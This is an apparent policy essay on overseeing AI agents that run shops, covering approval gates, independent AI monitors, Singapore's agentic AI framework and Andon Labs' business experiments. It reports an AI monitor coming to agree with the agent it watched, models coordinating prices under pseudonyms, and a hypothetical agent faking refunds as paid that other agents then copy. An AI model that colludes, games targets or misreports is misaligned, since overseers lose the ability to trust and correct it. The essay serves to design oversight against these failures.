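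The clerk faces a similar risk. Felix Carson, who works at Andon Market, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", in an article quoted by Slashdot. When Luna asks him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. A manager could blame him for leaving the floor if someone stole the hoodies while he was in the back, or for ignoring Luna if he stayed and a delivery spoiled. The deployer should tell clerks in writing that they may refuse an instruction for safety or security reasons. It should also not punish a supervisor who reviews the work properly but misses an error.

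Anthropic's data suggests that people may not keep approving each action an agent takes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took this to mean that as people gain experience, they stop approving every action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

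This might be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's agent, because the programmer is often at the screen and can usually restore an earlier version of the code. A shop's supervisor is unlikely to be watching at seven in the evening, and cannot unsend an email to the licensing office. So the shop should keep approval gates for actions that are hard to undo, and the data is a good reason to keep them few. A supervisor who gets 1,200 requests a month and has an "approve all" button would probably get into the habit of using it.

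### Using AI to watch AI

The nightly checks and the caps are ordinary software, but only a human or a language model can judge whether the agent was rude to a customer or misled a supplier. Since nobody will read every conversation in a large chain of shops, AI monitors are probably unavoidable, but they may not remain independent of the agents they watch.

Seymour Cash, the AI manager in Anthropic's office, came to agree with the agent it supervised. Andon Labs also noticed that its agents' language seemed to grow more exaggerated as they wrote to each other.

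Cheating might spread between agents in a similar way. Suppose one branch of an agent like Claudius meets a target for quick refunds by marking unpaid refunds as paid. The other branches could read this in their shared notes and start doing the same. It would be safer for the supervisor to remove the entry from those notes and keep a copy in the logs. If the supervisor only wrote "don't do this" under the entry, the agents would still see the example and might copy it.

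The monitor should read the agent's records without exchanging messages with it, and preferably run on another developer's model. Using a different model does not guarantee independence. In the simulated vending competition that Vending Times described, models from three developers emailed each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. A monitor that can write only to the supervisor cannot coordinate with the agent this way, though it can still share the agent's blind spots. The deployer can test for these by planting misbehaviour in the logs, much as it plants bad orders among the approvals.

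### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, in January 2026. Much of the plan for the shop would fit within it. The framework advises deployers to limit an agent's tools and permissions before launch, give it an identity traceable to a responsible human or department, and require approval at important points such as payments and irreversible actions. It also covers testing, gradual rollout, monitoring and ways to take a faulty agent offline. It says users should know what the agent can do and which person to contact when something goes wrong.

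The framework warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. It recommends that organisations train their reviewers and check that their oversight still works. Planted orders would be one way to check.

The framework is meant for many industries, so it lets the deployer choose a refund limit or a response time. A deployer could follow it conscientiously and still let a customer wait a week for a human. It also divides responsibility among several groups, including senior managers, product teams and security staff, but in a small shop one supervisor may set the agent's goals, approve its orders and answer complaints about them. The supervisor would then be reviewing their own decisions, so the deputy should handle complaints about anything the supervisor approved. A one-person company could pay an accountant or another shopkeeper to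 do this for an hour a month.

A deployer that follows the framework can still be sued. But a Californian or Swedish court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could look at published guidance to see which precautions were well known. After January 2026, a deployer would find it harder to argue that nobody had thought of giving customers a human contact.

### Pion and businesses that start with $1,000

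Pion, the platform that Andon Labs opened to outside users in September 2026, gives agents email, a web browser, secure computers, a bank account and a telephone. Slashdot reported that the company wants to enable many more experiments, in more industries than it could cover itself. According to technews, Andon Labs began this work to learn when AI systems would be able to acquire resources on their own, because a badly aligned system could spend what it earned on some other goal. The company acknowledged that large numbers of unattended businesses could lead to more accidents, and argued that strong automated monitoring has to come first. One summary described the proposed safeguards as rather abstract.

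An experiment that began on 30 November gives a better idea of what a platform can enforce. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Pion, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Andon Labs banned cold outreach (unsolicited messages to strangers) and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, and the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and $2,742 in losses. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost the least, an average of $89 each, and sold nothing.

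The starting capital capped spending, and the business that lost the most, Same Day Funeral Programs, lost about half of it after making two sales. The ban on cold outreach largely addresses Simon Willison's complaint that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. Easy refunds are a good rule too, but they would not be enough for every customer. If a family received programmes with the wrong name on them the night before a funeral, a refund would not help much. They would need someone who could get a corrected version printed by morning, and a business that allows no human help would have nobody for them to ask if the agent got it wrong again.

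Andon Labs' prediction that humans cannot stay in the loop seems too pessimistic for a chain of shops. The approvals in the plan take five hours a month, and handling ten complaints a week at six minutes each would take about four more. One supervisor working 150 hours a month could cover about 16 shops, and 60 supervisors could cover nearly 1,000. Supervision would cost about $450 per shop per month. A shop paying $7,500 in rent could afford that, but a business that started with $1,000 would use up that money in a little over two months.

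Most very small businesses would make fewer than 40 decisions a day, so they could share supervisors, as small companies share accountants. Pion is a convenient place to arrange this because Andon Labs decides who may use it. The company could refuse to activate an agent's bank account until the user had named a supervisor and a deputy, published a phone number that one of them answers, and stopped the agent once as a test.
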